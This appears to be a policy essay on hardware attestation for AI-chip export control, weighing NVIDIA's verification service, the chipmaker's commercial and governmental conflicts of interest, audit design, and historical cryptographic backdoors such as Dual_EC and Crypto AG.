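Composite attestation gives the regulator information that NRAS alone does not. Intel's part covers the protected virtual machine that runs the GPU driver. Intel's token also includes fingerprints of the reference data used to check the processor, so an auditor could later find out which version Intel used. NVIDIA's list of GPU claims contains no equivalent.

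Intel can sign a token even when the processor has not passed every check. In Intel's composite example, the signed token gives the processor's security status as "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories. The regulator needs its own rule for such cases. The example token is valid for only five minutes, so a regulator that stores it is keeping a record of a past state.

### What the verifier has power over

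The endorser decides which keys belong to genuine chips, and the verifier decides what those chips must report to pass. Under the passport model, the regulator sees only the verifier's signed verdict.

The verifier can change its policy while the chips stay the same. Until December 2024, NRAS passed GPUs running pre-release drivers, whose reference files have certificates that NVIDIA marks as on hold. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, these GPUs now fail unless the request includes a setting that allows them. NVIDIA announced this change, which made the default stricter, but the token doesn't identify the policy used, so an unannounced loosening could go unnoticed. The operator may also be the one making the request, and could use the setting to choose the lenient rule. When the setting lets a GPU pass, the token includes a warning, and a regulator should reject any token with that warning.

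A verifier can also treat customers differently. NRAS receives the requester's network address, the GPU's identity and, in many cases, a key that identifies the customer's account. Intel warns that requests without such a key may be throttled and have no guaranteed availability. This is an ordinary commercial distinction, but a verifier could use the same information to apply a softer policy to a favoured customer. A regulator that holds the evidence could test for this by resubmitting it from an unrelated account, with the same nonce, and comparing the verdicts. The test would not detect favouritism towards particular GPUs, because the evidence includes their identities and both accounts would get the same false verdict.

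The verifier can hide a failure just by signing a passing verdict. It needs no chip key or false certificate, and it could even sign without receiving any evidence. A false verdict deceives only those who rely on that verifier, whereas an endorser who forges a report under a proper certificate can deceive every honest verifier. Anyone who kept the real evidence can also expose a false verdict by having another verifier appraise that evidence.

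The verifier's logs can reveal more than those of a certificate status service. NRAS receives the full evidence, including firmware measurements, and its logs can show which GPUs appear together in a request. Over time, NVIDIA could use this to work out the size and composition of a customer's cluster.

Finally, the verifier can refuse to answer. A refusal leaves the chip's certificates valid, unlike revocation by the endorser, which makes the chip fail with every verifier that checks for revocation. Another verifier can therefore take over, but it would still need reference values, which for these GPUs also come from NVIDIA.

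NVIDIA runs NRAS in what it calls a secure, attested enclave, a protected area of a server that can produce evidence about its own software. This could limit several of these powers if outsiders could obtain that evidence and compare it with published code, but NVIDIA's introduction to the service offers neither the evidence nor the code. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the service over local appraisal, which makes sense for a customer worried about malware on its own server but does not help a regulator who doubts NVIDIA.

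### Warranty, suspension and data retention

Commercial users need a paid licence. In its general licence agreement, revised in May, NVIDIA (2026) promises that a paid product will substantially match its documentation for 30 days after delivery, and it makes a limited promise about malware. Otherwise, it supplies the software "as-is" and does not promise to correct errors. It generally limits its liability to what it received for the product over the previous twelve months, or $100 for free software, with exceptions that include fraud. NVIDIA makes these promises to the customer, often the data-centre operator, so a regulator misled by a wrong verdict would probably have no claim under the contract unless it had bought the licence itself.

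NVIDIA may suspend a customer whose payment is overdue. It may also terminate the agreement, with advance written notice, for a serious breach or if it reasonably judges that termination is necessary to comply with the law. A service-level agreement covers paid use of the attestation services.

The free version for research has much weaker terms. NVIDIA excludes it from the service-level agreement and forbids its use in production (NVIDIA, 2025). Under the accompanying cloud agreement, NVIDIA may suspend a free service at any time for any reason (NVIDIA, 2025). Customers also need NVIDIA's written approval to disclose security test results, so a researcher who found a flaw in the free verifier might need that approval before warning a regulator.

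NVIDIA (2026) forbids cloud companies to stop their customers from using its attestation services directly, under its terms for confidential computing. A customer who doubts a cloud company's copy of a verdict can therefore check it with NVIDIA.

The privacy notice for NRAS allows NVIDIA to collect network addresses, GPU identities and device certificates to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. NVIDIA says it will delete the data when it no longer needs it for these purposes, but gives no time limit. The commercial terms also list the GPU's "device unique identity key pair" among the information NVIDIA may collect. Read literally, this includes the private key, and anyone who had that key could forge the GPU's reports. The wording is probably a drafting mistake, since Gu and colleagues found that only one security processor inside the H100 can access its identity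 key, and verification needs only the public key. A regulator should still ask NVIDIA to correct it.

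## The chipmaker's commercial interest in the verdict

NVIDIA's income depends on how many chips its customers buy. A regulator that acts on the verdicts of NVIDIA's verification service is therefore asking the company to report on its own customers.

An adverse verdict can hurt the chipmaker. A licensing office may stop further shipments to the customer. The investigation that follows may show that the chipmaker let a factory key leak, or sold to a buyer it should have turned away. If failures look common, legislators may impose stricter rules on every chip it exports.

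### How the interest could distort a verdict

The most obvious danger is that the chipmaker passes a chip that should fail. The operator keeps its licence and the chipmaker keeps its customer, so neither has a reason to complain. The chipmaker could sign a false verdict, but a lenient policy is easier because nobody has to lie and engineers can defend it on technical grounds. For example, the chipmaker could keep accepting old firmware with a known flaw because an important customer finds updates disruptive.

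The chipmaker can also avoid having bad news to report by looking less closely. It might leave a monitoring tool optional, let operators switch off the integrity check, or never compare the identities it sees in attestations with its sales records. An outsider would find it hard to tell this from an ordinary effort to save money.

A commercial interest can also produce false failures. Used accelerators compete with new ones, and a chipmaker could make used ones fail attestation by withdrawing the reference values for old models. The integrity check in Fleet Intelligence covers only NVIDIA's two latest generations. NVIDIA may have good engineering reasons for this, but a regulator that made the check compulsory would push owners of older GPUs to replace them. A chipmaker whose service appraised whole servers could also be strict about a rival's network cards or processors. False failures are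 easier to discover than false passes because the operator has a reason to complain.

### When candour pays

Suppose a chipmaker discovers that a large customer has diverted chips. If it tells the regulator, it loses *L*, which covers cancelled sales, legal costs and the effect of any new rules. If it keeps quiet, outsiders may still discover the concealment, with probability *q*. In that case it loses *F*, which includes fines, lost trust and everything it would have lost by reporting. Concealment costs *q* × *F* on average, so candour pays when

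*q* × *F* > *L*, or equivalently *q* > *L*/*F*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting costs the chipmaker *L* = $200 million and exposed concealment costs it *F* = $1 billion. The chance of exposure, *q*, must then exceed 20% for reporting to cost less than keeping quiet. If journalists, customs officers and informants together have only a 10% chance of exposing the concealment, keeping quiet costs $100 million on average, half as much as reporting.

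If a second verifier has an independent chance *r* of exposing the concealment, *q* becomes 1 − 0.9 × (1 − *r*).

| Second verifier's chance of exposing the concealment (*r*) | Total chance of discovery (*q*) | Average cost of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| No second verifier | 10% | $100 million |
| About 11% | 20% | $200 million |
| 25% | 32.5% | $325 million |
| 50% | 55% | $550 million |

The second verifier does not have to be very good. If it recognises 60% of the false passes it examines, rechecking about a fifth of all cases is enough to make candour cheaper for the chipmaker, as long as the chipmaker cannot predict which cases will be rechecked. But if the second verifier uses the chipmaker's own reference values, it will pass the same bad firmware, and *q* will hardly change.

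Delayed discovery weakens the incentive. If discovery takes five years and the company discounts future losses at 10% a year, a $1 billion penalty is worth about $621 million today, and *q* must exceed 32%. Managers who expect to leave before then may discount the penalty more heavily.

The model also explains why a company might prefer not to know. Suppose the penalty is only $300 million for a chipmaker that can show it was unaware of the diversion. Even if an internal inquiry cost nothing, looking for diversion and reporting it would pay only if *q* exceeded two-thirds (200/300). A regulator that punishes concealment severely but ignorance lightly therefore gives chipmakers a reason not to investigate.

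American export rules are meant to close this gap. In a March 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren cite official guidance that "self-blinding" does not protect an exporter and counts against it in enforcement. The regulations also allow officials to infer knowledge from a person's wilful avoidance of facts. But it is difficult to prove that a company avoided facts when it designed the monitoring system and decided what the system would record.

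### NVIDIA's statements on diversion

In May 2025, while NVIDIA was lobbying against export restrictions, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that the systems were too heavy to smuggle easily and that customers monitored themselves carefully. Banks and Warren pointed out that Singapore was already investigating diversion and that Malaysia's imports of GPUs had risen by more than 3,000% in a year. They concluded that Commerce could no longer base licences on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome".

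Estimates of the scale have since grown. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April, estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips was smuggled to China through 2025. The range is wide because nobody can count undetected smuggling directly. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. In September, the research group C4ADS (2026) mapped routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. A month later, NVIDIA called the diversion found by governments and the media insignificant, "a drop in the bucket" beside China's domestic computing power. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is hard to reconcile with that description.

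Huang changed his position in December. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang admitted under oath in a closed interview on 1 December that some chips had gone to China. Two days later, Huang admitted this publicly at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he said the chips were diverted after NVIDIA had sold them to computer manufacturers. CBS News quotes him as having "great confidence" that NVIDIA's own customers do not send chips to China.

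The two statements are compatible if the smugglers buy from NVIDIA's customers or from companies further along the chain. Huang told the senators that these end users were hard to identify because "they're not my customers". That is a fair explanation, but a regulator wants attestation in order to find out what happens to chips after the first sale. A chipmaker that knows little about later owners can still vouch for a chip's identity, but its general assurances about where its chips have gone deserve much less weight.

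### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the NVIDIA partner whose case revived the chip bills in Congress, is a cloud company in Singapore. Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of their investigation in November. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations in 2024, after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring. In May 2025 its investigators asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

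NVIDIA stresses that it stopped the sales voluntarily. Commerce had not put Megaspeed on its Entity List of restricted parties or sent NVIDIA an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. NVIDIA therefore did more than the government had formally required, and it lost sales as a result. But it stopped the sales after the investigators' request for records, so the decision is weak evidence that NVIDIA would have acted on its own information.

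*Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, lists things Huang did not know or could not recall, including how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company and why it had stopped selling to it. The chief executive of a very large company may not know such details about one customer. But at the Senate hearing, Huang said that NVIDIA was still investigating Megaspeed affiliates it had learned about from recent news reports.

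Press reports also raise the possibility that NVIDIA influenced the inquiry. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Commerce halted its work and passed the case to the Justice Department after NVIDIA's general counsel contacted investigators and cited a senior Commerce official's approval. Commerce officials denied that the senior official had told investigators to share information with NVIDIA or had interfered in the case. In the departments' timeline, the transfer is the next step after the inspection.

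No court or agency has found that Megaspeed diverted chips, or that NVIDIA knowingly sold to a smuggler. Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found too little evidence that the company's former chief executive committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they are still investigating the company and six other people. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or NVIDIA.

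On the public evidence, the Megaspeed case is more consistent with the incentive to look less closely than with the incentive to conceal. Government monitoring prompted the investigation, and NVIDIA's block came later. The case did not involve attestation, so it does not show how NVIDIA would have behaved if its own service had flagged Megaspeed's chips.

### Private and public views on tracking

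Some of a chipmaker's most valuable statements to a regulator are about what its chips could do, such as whether they could be tracked. A company that admits tracking is easy may soon face a law that requires it, so it has a commercial interest in understating what its chips could do.

Representative Bill Foster said in an interview published by *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November 2026 that NVIDIA had privately called the Chip Security Act's tracking feasible. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "never put anything in writing", but that its reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA did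 not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

Other evidence supports Foster on the technical point. Independent experts told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in NVIDIA's chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate that rolling out the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million.

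The private and public positions do not strictly contradict each other. A trade association speaks for many companies, some of which may be less well prepared than NVIDIA, and a feature that works in a laboratory can still fail across millions of chips. The associations have asked for validation at global scale before any mandate. But the difference suited NVIDIA, which could be helpful to a lawmaker in private while its association argued against the rule in public, and which left no document that anyone could quote against it. Transformer suggests a commercial motive, since foreign customers may distrust chips that report to Washington and buy elsewhere. A regulator should therefore get a chipmaker's technical assessments in writing and have an independent laboratory test them.

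### The case for relying on the chipmaker

The chipmaker knows its hardware better than anyone. It has the design files, the test results and failure reports from thousands of customers, so it can often tell a firmware bug from an attack. An outside verifier with less information might pass a subtle forgery or fail many honest operators, and either mistake could discredit the scheme.

NVIDIA also has a reputation to lose. Customers pay for confidential computing because they believe the company's attestations are true. If one verdict were proven false, banks, hospitals and governments would doubt all its other verdicts. In the model's terms, *F* is large for a company of this kind, perhaps much larger than any fine.

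The fines can be large too. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the civil penalty for a large unlawful transaction can reach twice its value, and Commerce can bar the violator from exporting. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server builder Supermicro with conspiring to send about $510 million worth of servers to China. A company liable for a scheme of that size could face a civil penalty of just over $1 billion.

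Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate that NVIDIA had also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. Its board has a new committee on national security and export control, and the chief security officer will report directly to Huang. These changes should make it harder for a sales team to ignore a warning. However, Huang did not describe any role for the new posts or the committee in appraising attestations, and they all answer to a company that profits from the sales they review. Huang now says that no company can stop smuggling alone.

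These arguments support using the chipmaker's knowledge, but they are weaker reasons to give the company the final decision, because reputation and fines deter concealment only to the extent that someone else might discover it.

### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

Factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat offer a test of how far reputation restrains an inspector with a conflict of interest. The state requires plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits. Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own private auditor. The auditors had a professional reputation and an official accreditation to protect, but they also wanted the plant's business the following year.

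*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. In the reformed system, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon after the original visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

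Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they invented numbers to satisfy the regulator. The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from hiring more honest people.

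The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system, and the worst polluters cut the most. Some plants evidently found it cheaper to clean up once false reports were harder to get.

The trial is evidence against relying on reputation alone, but NVIDIA differs from a small audit firm. Its reputation is worth far more, and a false verdict from an automated service would probably leave logs that several employees could see, whereas an auditor can just write down a lower number. In other respects, NVIDIA's conflict of interest is worse. The auditors earned a fee for each report, while NVIDIA earns money from all the chips the customer buys and may have its own mistakes to hide.

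The researchers introduced the reforms together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Bond ratings provide separate evidence about the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Both agencies had valuable reputations throughout, but Standard & Poor's ratings, which had been lower than Moody's, rose to match them after it too began charging issuers in 1974. The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the temptation to rate generously was greatest.

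### Who pays, who assigns and who rechecks

A regulator could copy the payment reform by charging a flat fee on each exported chip and using the money to pay verifiers a fixed rate, whatever the verdict. This would work for an independent firm or a university laboratory, but it would do little to change a chipmaker's incentives, because verification fees are trivial compared with its chip sales. The verifier that decides whether a licence continues should therefore be a company that does not sell the chips. NVIDIA could still supply reference values, technical advice and a second opinion on the verdict.

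The operator should not choose the verifier either. The regulator could keep a list of approved verifiers and send each batch of evidence to one of them at random. This requires the background-check model, or at least a rule that operators hand over the raw evidence as well as the verdict. The regulator cannot assign the endorser at random, because only NVIDIA can certify the keys it puts in its GPUs.

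The regulator would send a random sample of the evidence to a second verifier for rechecking, without telling the first. If one in every hundred chips that the first verifier passed should have failed, a recheck of 300 passed chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error. The regulator could link verifiers' pay to accuracy, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and remove verifiers whose results often proved wrong.

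The engineers in Gujarat, however, measured the smokestacks again, whereas a second appraisal of the same signed report is closer to checking the auditors' arithmetic. A second appraisal can expose a lenient policy or a false verdict, but it cannot find a chip that never reported or a certificate for a chip that does not exist. Some rechecks should therefore happen in the data centre, where inspectors can compare serial numbers with the licence and send a random number to a chip in front of them. Banks and Warren asked Commerce for independent, in-person checks of end users before it reauthorised licences, and the joint inspection of Megaspeed shows that such visits are possible when the host country cooperates.

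Regulators can also reduce what a chipmaker loses by reporting a problem. American export rules already treat voluntary disclosure of a violation as a mitigating factor. If similar leniency halved *L* in the invented example to $100 million, reporting would be less expensive than staying silent once the chance of discovery exceeded 10%. Leniency should depend on the chipmaker having looked for problems, for instance by regularly comparing the identities in attestations with its sales records. Otherwise a chipmaker could still avoid having anything to disclose by not looking.

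## Pressure from the chipmaker's home government

Flat fees and surprise rechecks can weaken a chipmaker's commercial motive to lie, but they do little against an order from its home government. A chipmaker that would lose money by lying may still lie if refusing means prosecution. The home country of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel is the United States, and Huawei's is China.

Four demands from a home state would affect attestation. The government could tell the company to:

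- issue false endorsements;
- withdraw true endorsements, or refuse to issue them;
- hand over the evidence that its verification service receives;
- keep quiet about a flaw in its chips.

Neither country appears to have a law specifically about chip attestation. The powers below are more general, and no published court ruling seems to apply them to an endorser or verifier.

### False endorsements

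A government might want the chipmaker to certify a key that is not in any real chip, so that an intelligence agency's computer can pass as a licensed accelerator. It might also want restricted chips in its own data centres to pass as permitted ones.

The nearest American precedent for a compelled signature is a February 2016 order to Apple. A federal magistrate in California ordered the company to write and sign software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction. The phone would run only code with Apple's signature, so the FBI needed the company's signing key as well as its engineers. Apple fought the order, arguing among other things that it compelled speech. A magistrate in New York refused a similar request the same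 month. The FBI then got into the California phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the question.

A false chip certificate would be harder to obtain under the All Writs Act, because the Act supports a court that already has a case before it, and an operation to deceive a foreign regulator would usually have none. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts for national defence, but using it to compel a false statement would stretch a law about supplying goods and services.

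Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun arguing that Chinese law does not let agencies order companies to plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether a Chinese company could effectively refuse. Clarke's point is more useful to a foreign regulator, which has to predict what the company would do.

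Governments can also apply pressure without citing a statute. NVIDIA's board forced Huang out in November 2026 and reinstated him a week and a half later. *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* (Ma, 2026) reports that pressure from President Trump helped bring him back, and that the board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government. Nothing suggests that anyone discussed attestation, but a chief executive who owes the job partly to the president may find it hard to refuse a private request.

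A false endorsement would be at least as hard to detect remotely if a government were involved. To detect it, a foreign regulator would need an inspection, a contradiction between two reports, or an employee willing to talk.

### Withdrawn and refused endorsements

The legal basis for withdrawal is much firmer. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. American sanctions normally forbid companies to provide services to sanctioned people and firms. Export rules separately forbid them to service products they know were exported illegally. Signing a certificate or answering a revocation query may or may not count as a service, but a cautious company would probably stop doing both without waiting for a court to decide.

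China has comparable tools. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers services as well as goods and technology. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government restrict dealings with foreign persons it lists, and organisations in China must comply.

Endorsers have already withdrawn under sanctions. Websites, like chips, prove their identity with certificates, which they get from commercial certificate authorities. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western certificate authorities, including DigiCert, revoked the certificates of sanctioned Russian banks or stopped serving the banks. Visitors to an affected bank's website could then get a security warning. In March 2022 the Russian government set up its own certificate authority, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not accept its root key. To avoid the warnings, Russians had to switch to a domestic browser such as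 Yandex's or install the root key themselves, which would technically allow the state to impersonate other websites to them.

A bank can at least create a new key and ask another authority to certify it, but an accelerator's identity key is fixed at the factory. Any substitute endorser would therefore have to vouch for a key that the original chipmaker put there.

A foreign regulator would notice a withdrawal quickly but might misjudge the reason. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that NVIDIA had more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips and had tightened vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. An outsider could not tell from the shorter list whether NVIDIA was exercising ordinary caution, feared prosecution or had received an official request. If NVIDIA refused attestation services to the customers it dropped, their governments would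 be equally unsure why.

### Access to the evidence

Several American laws might let the government see a verification service's logs and the evidence it holds:

- The Stored Communications Act covers companies that store or process data for the public. Since the CLOUD Act of 2018, such companies must produce data they control even if it is in another country. An online verifier plausibly qualifies, at least in part.
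- Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government make service providers help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. In 2024 Congress extended the definition of a provider to many companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. It is less clear that a chip's automated report is a communication of the person under surveillance. Congress also renews the section only for limited periods, so its reach can change.
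- Export control law lets Commerce demand records from exporters, which may be the simplest route for NVIDIA's sales abroad.

Under Article 35 of China's Data Security Law, organisations must cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. Article 36 forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If a foreign regulator counts as a law enforcement body, a verifier in China could therefore have to show Beijing evidence that it cannot show the regulator without approval.

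Copying a file does not change the verdict, so the foreign regulator would not notice the copying. Both countries can also order companies to keep government requests for data secret. The regulator's only real protection is to send the chipmaker less data.

### Silence about a flaw

China's 2021 vulnerability rules come closest to addressing one of the four demands directly. A product's maker must report a newly discovered flaw to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also restrict publication before a fix is ready and bar people who look for flaws from sharing unpublished ones with foreigners other than the product's maker. This last ban mainly targets researchers, although a company's own security team does similar work. Makers must also fix flaws promptly and inform users, so the rules do not authorise permanent silence. But Chinese officials may know how to forge a chip's evidence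 weeks before a Western regulator hears of the flaw.

No general US law requires a chipmaker to report flaws to the government or lets the government stop it from disclosing them. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process policy, officials decide whether to disclose flaws that government agencies find, and they may keep some secret for intelligence use. Listed companies must disclose serious cybersecurity incidents to investors, but the attorney general can delay this on national security grounds. A company that learns of a flaw through classified work may also have to keep it secret. But a chipmaker that found a flaw on its own could usually publish it.

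In the worst known case, governments relied on secret ownership rather than a legal order. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it, and they arranged for it to sell many customers machines whose codes they could break. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. *The Washington Post* and German and Swiss broadcasters revealed the full story in 2020. Most employees had not known, and customers had trusted the company partly because Switzerland was neutral. A regulator therefore also needs to know who owns and influences the endorser, because a government other than that of its home country may control it.

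Dual_EC was a random number generator that the US standards institute, NIST, published in 2006 with help from the National Security Agency (NSA). It used two public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but recovering the number from the result is hard. Each step computed *r* = *x*(*sP*) from the secret state *s*, where *x*(·) is a point's horizontal coordinate. The generator then output most of the bits of *x*(*rQ*) as the random number and set the next state to *x*(*rP*).

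Suppose someone chose the points so that *P* = *dQ* and kept *d*. That person could take one output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the 16 missing bits and recover the point *rQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives

*d*(*rQ*) = *r*(*dQ*) = *rP*,

and with it the next state and every later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, but nobody could tell from *P* and *Q* whether anyone held *d*. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST later withdrew the generator. An accelerator that created its identity key with such a generator could leave the factory with a valid certificate and a private key that an outsider could compute, and the chipmaker might not know.

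Suspicion can also be wrong, or at least greatly exaggerated. The NSA supplied the "seed" numbers for several widely used elliptic curves in an American standard adopted in 2000, without explaining where the numbers came from. A one-way function turns each seed into a curve. Critics worried that the agency had tried huge numbers of seeds until it found curves with a weakness only it knew. One NSA employee remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people searched for the phrase for years.

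On 16 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its internal models had taken less than half an hour to trace the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result, as he reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). If the clock counted in seconds, a year offers only about 32 million starting values, so even someone who picked the moment deliberately could not have searched for a very rare weakness. This origin makes a backdoor much less plausible, but it does not quite prove that the curves are sound.

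Before 2013, outsiders had similar reasons to distrust Dual_EC and the curves, since both relied on unexplained numbers from the same agency. Dual_EC gave more cause for concern, because Shumow and Ferguson had shown exactly how a backdoor in it would work, and nobody has shown this for the curves. The suspicion about Dual_EC proved right, but the case against the curves is now much weaker. Chipmakers could avoid some of this doubt by documenting where such numbers come from when they choose them.

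### The dispute over the H20

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has publicly alleged that NVIDIA's chips contain something hidden. On 31 July 2025 it summoned the company over the H20, a slower GPU that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with American export limits. Fortune (2025) reported that officials asked about the risk that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

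Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice, in which the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. The regulator also cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly said that NVIDIA's tracking and shutdown technologies were mature. The notice described no test of an H20. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into their devices and use special signals to control them.

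The legal threat was modest at first. As Geopolitechs explains, the three laws cited in the notice allow officials to summon a company and require it to correct problems, and the likely fines are no more than about 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would be much more serious. China opened one into the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May, after which operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products.

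NVIDIA denied the accusation the same day. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argued that such controls should never exist, because hostile actors would find and exploit them. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, and contrasted this with optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent. That distinction has since become harder to maintain, because NVIDIA now requires some foreign cloud customers to adopt Fleet Intelligence.

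The American proposals do not call for what China fears most. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes bill text that bars reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would limit where a chip works. Transformer also notes that measuring ping delay needs no backdoor. However, a Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm that new firmware only answers pings. The buyer has only NVIDIA's assurance, as does an American regulator who wants to know whether NVIDIA's attestations are sound.

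In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip made for China. By July 2026 Beijing was reportedly ready to allow limited purchases of the H200, a much stronger chip. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief for companies short of computing power while China still pursued self-sufficiency. The first H200s arrived in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, must stay outside the mainland. In November *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (CNews, 2026) reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting idle in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to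 enter the mainland.

Industrial policy explains most of this at least as well as fear of a backdoor does. Officials with proof that NVIDIA could disable its chips would be unlikely to admit even a limited number of stronger ones from the same company. But a government that only suspected a backdoor might admit them and keep them out of sensitive systems. The public record does not show which motive was behind the decisions.

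### Huawei as the endorser

A Western regulator would have much the same doubts about attestations endorsed by Huawei. Britain tried to resolve similar doubts about Huawei's telecoms equipment through a centre in Banbury, which Huawei paid for and which examined the company's products and source code from 2010. A board led by British officials later oversaw the centre. In 2019 the board could still offer only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not reliably confirm that the code it had read was the code in the equipment. The board also reported serious defects, which British security officials blamed on poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. In 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, after American sanctions cast doubt on the company's future supply of chips.

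Nine years of privileged access had not given Britain confidence in Huawei's products. A regulator that receives only certificates and verdicts from Huawei would know far less about them than Britain did.

American companies probably have a better chance than Chinese ones of resisting an improper demand from their government. Apple could refuse the FBI in public and argue its case before a judge, and it is hard to imagine Huawei doing the same with China's security ministry. But some American surveillance orders are secret, and a Chinese regulator could not tell whether NVIDIA had successfully resisted one, tried and failed, or never received one. China is therefore likely to reject NVIDIA's assurances, as some Western governments reject Huawei's.

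### Lost sales as a deterrent

Some analysts expect the risk of lost sales to restrain governments. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that chip-level controls could drive buyers towards rivals that seem more neutral, perhaps in Europe or Israel. It compares this with Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets partly over concerns about American control through the software. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Chinese commentators likewise predicted that a proven backdoor would severely damage NVIDIA's business worldwide.

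The Clipper chip supports this argument. The US government introduced it in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while still letting officials listen in. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw the following year. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act. But the government had announced Clipper's backdoor, so buyers knew about it and could avoid the chip.

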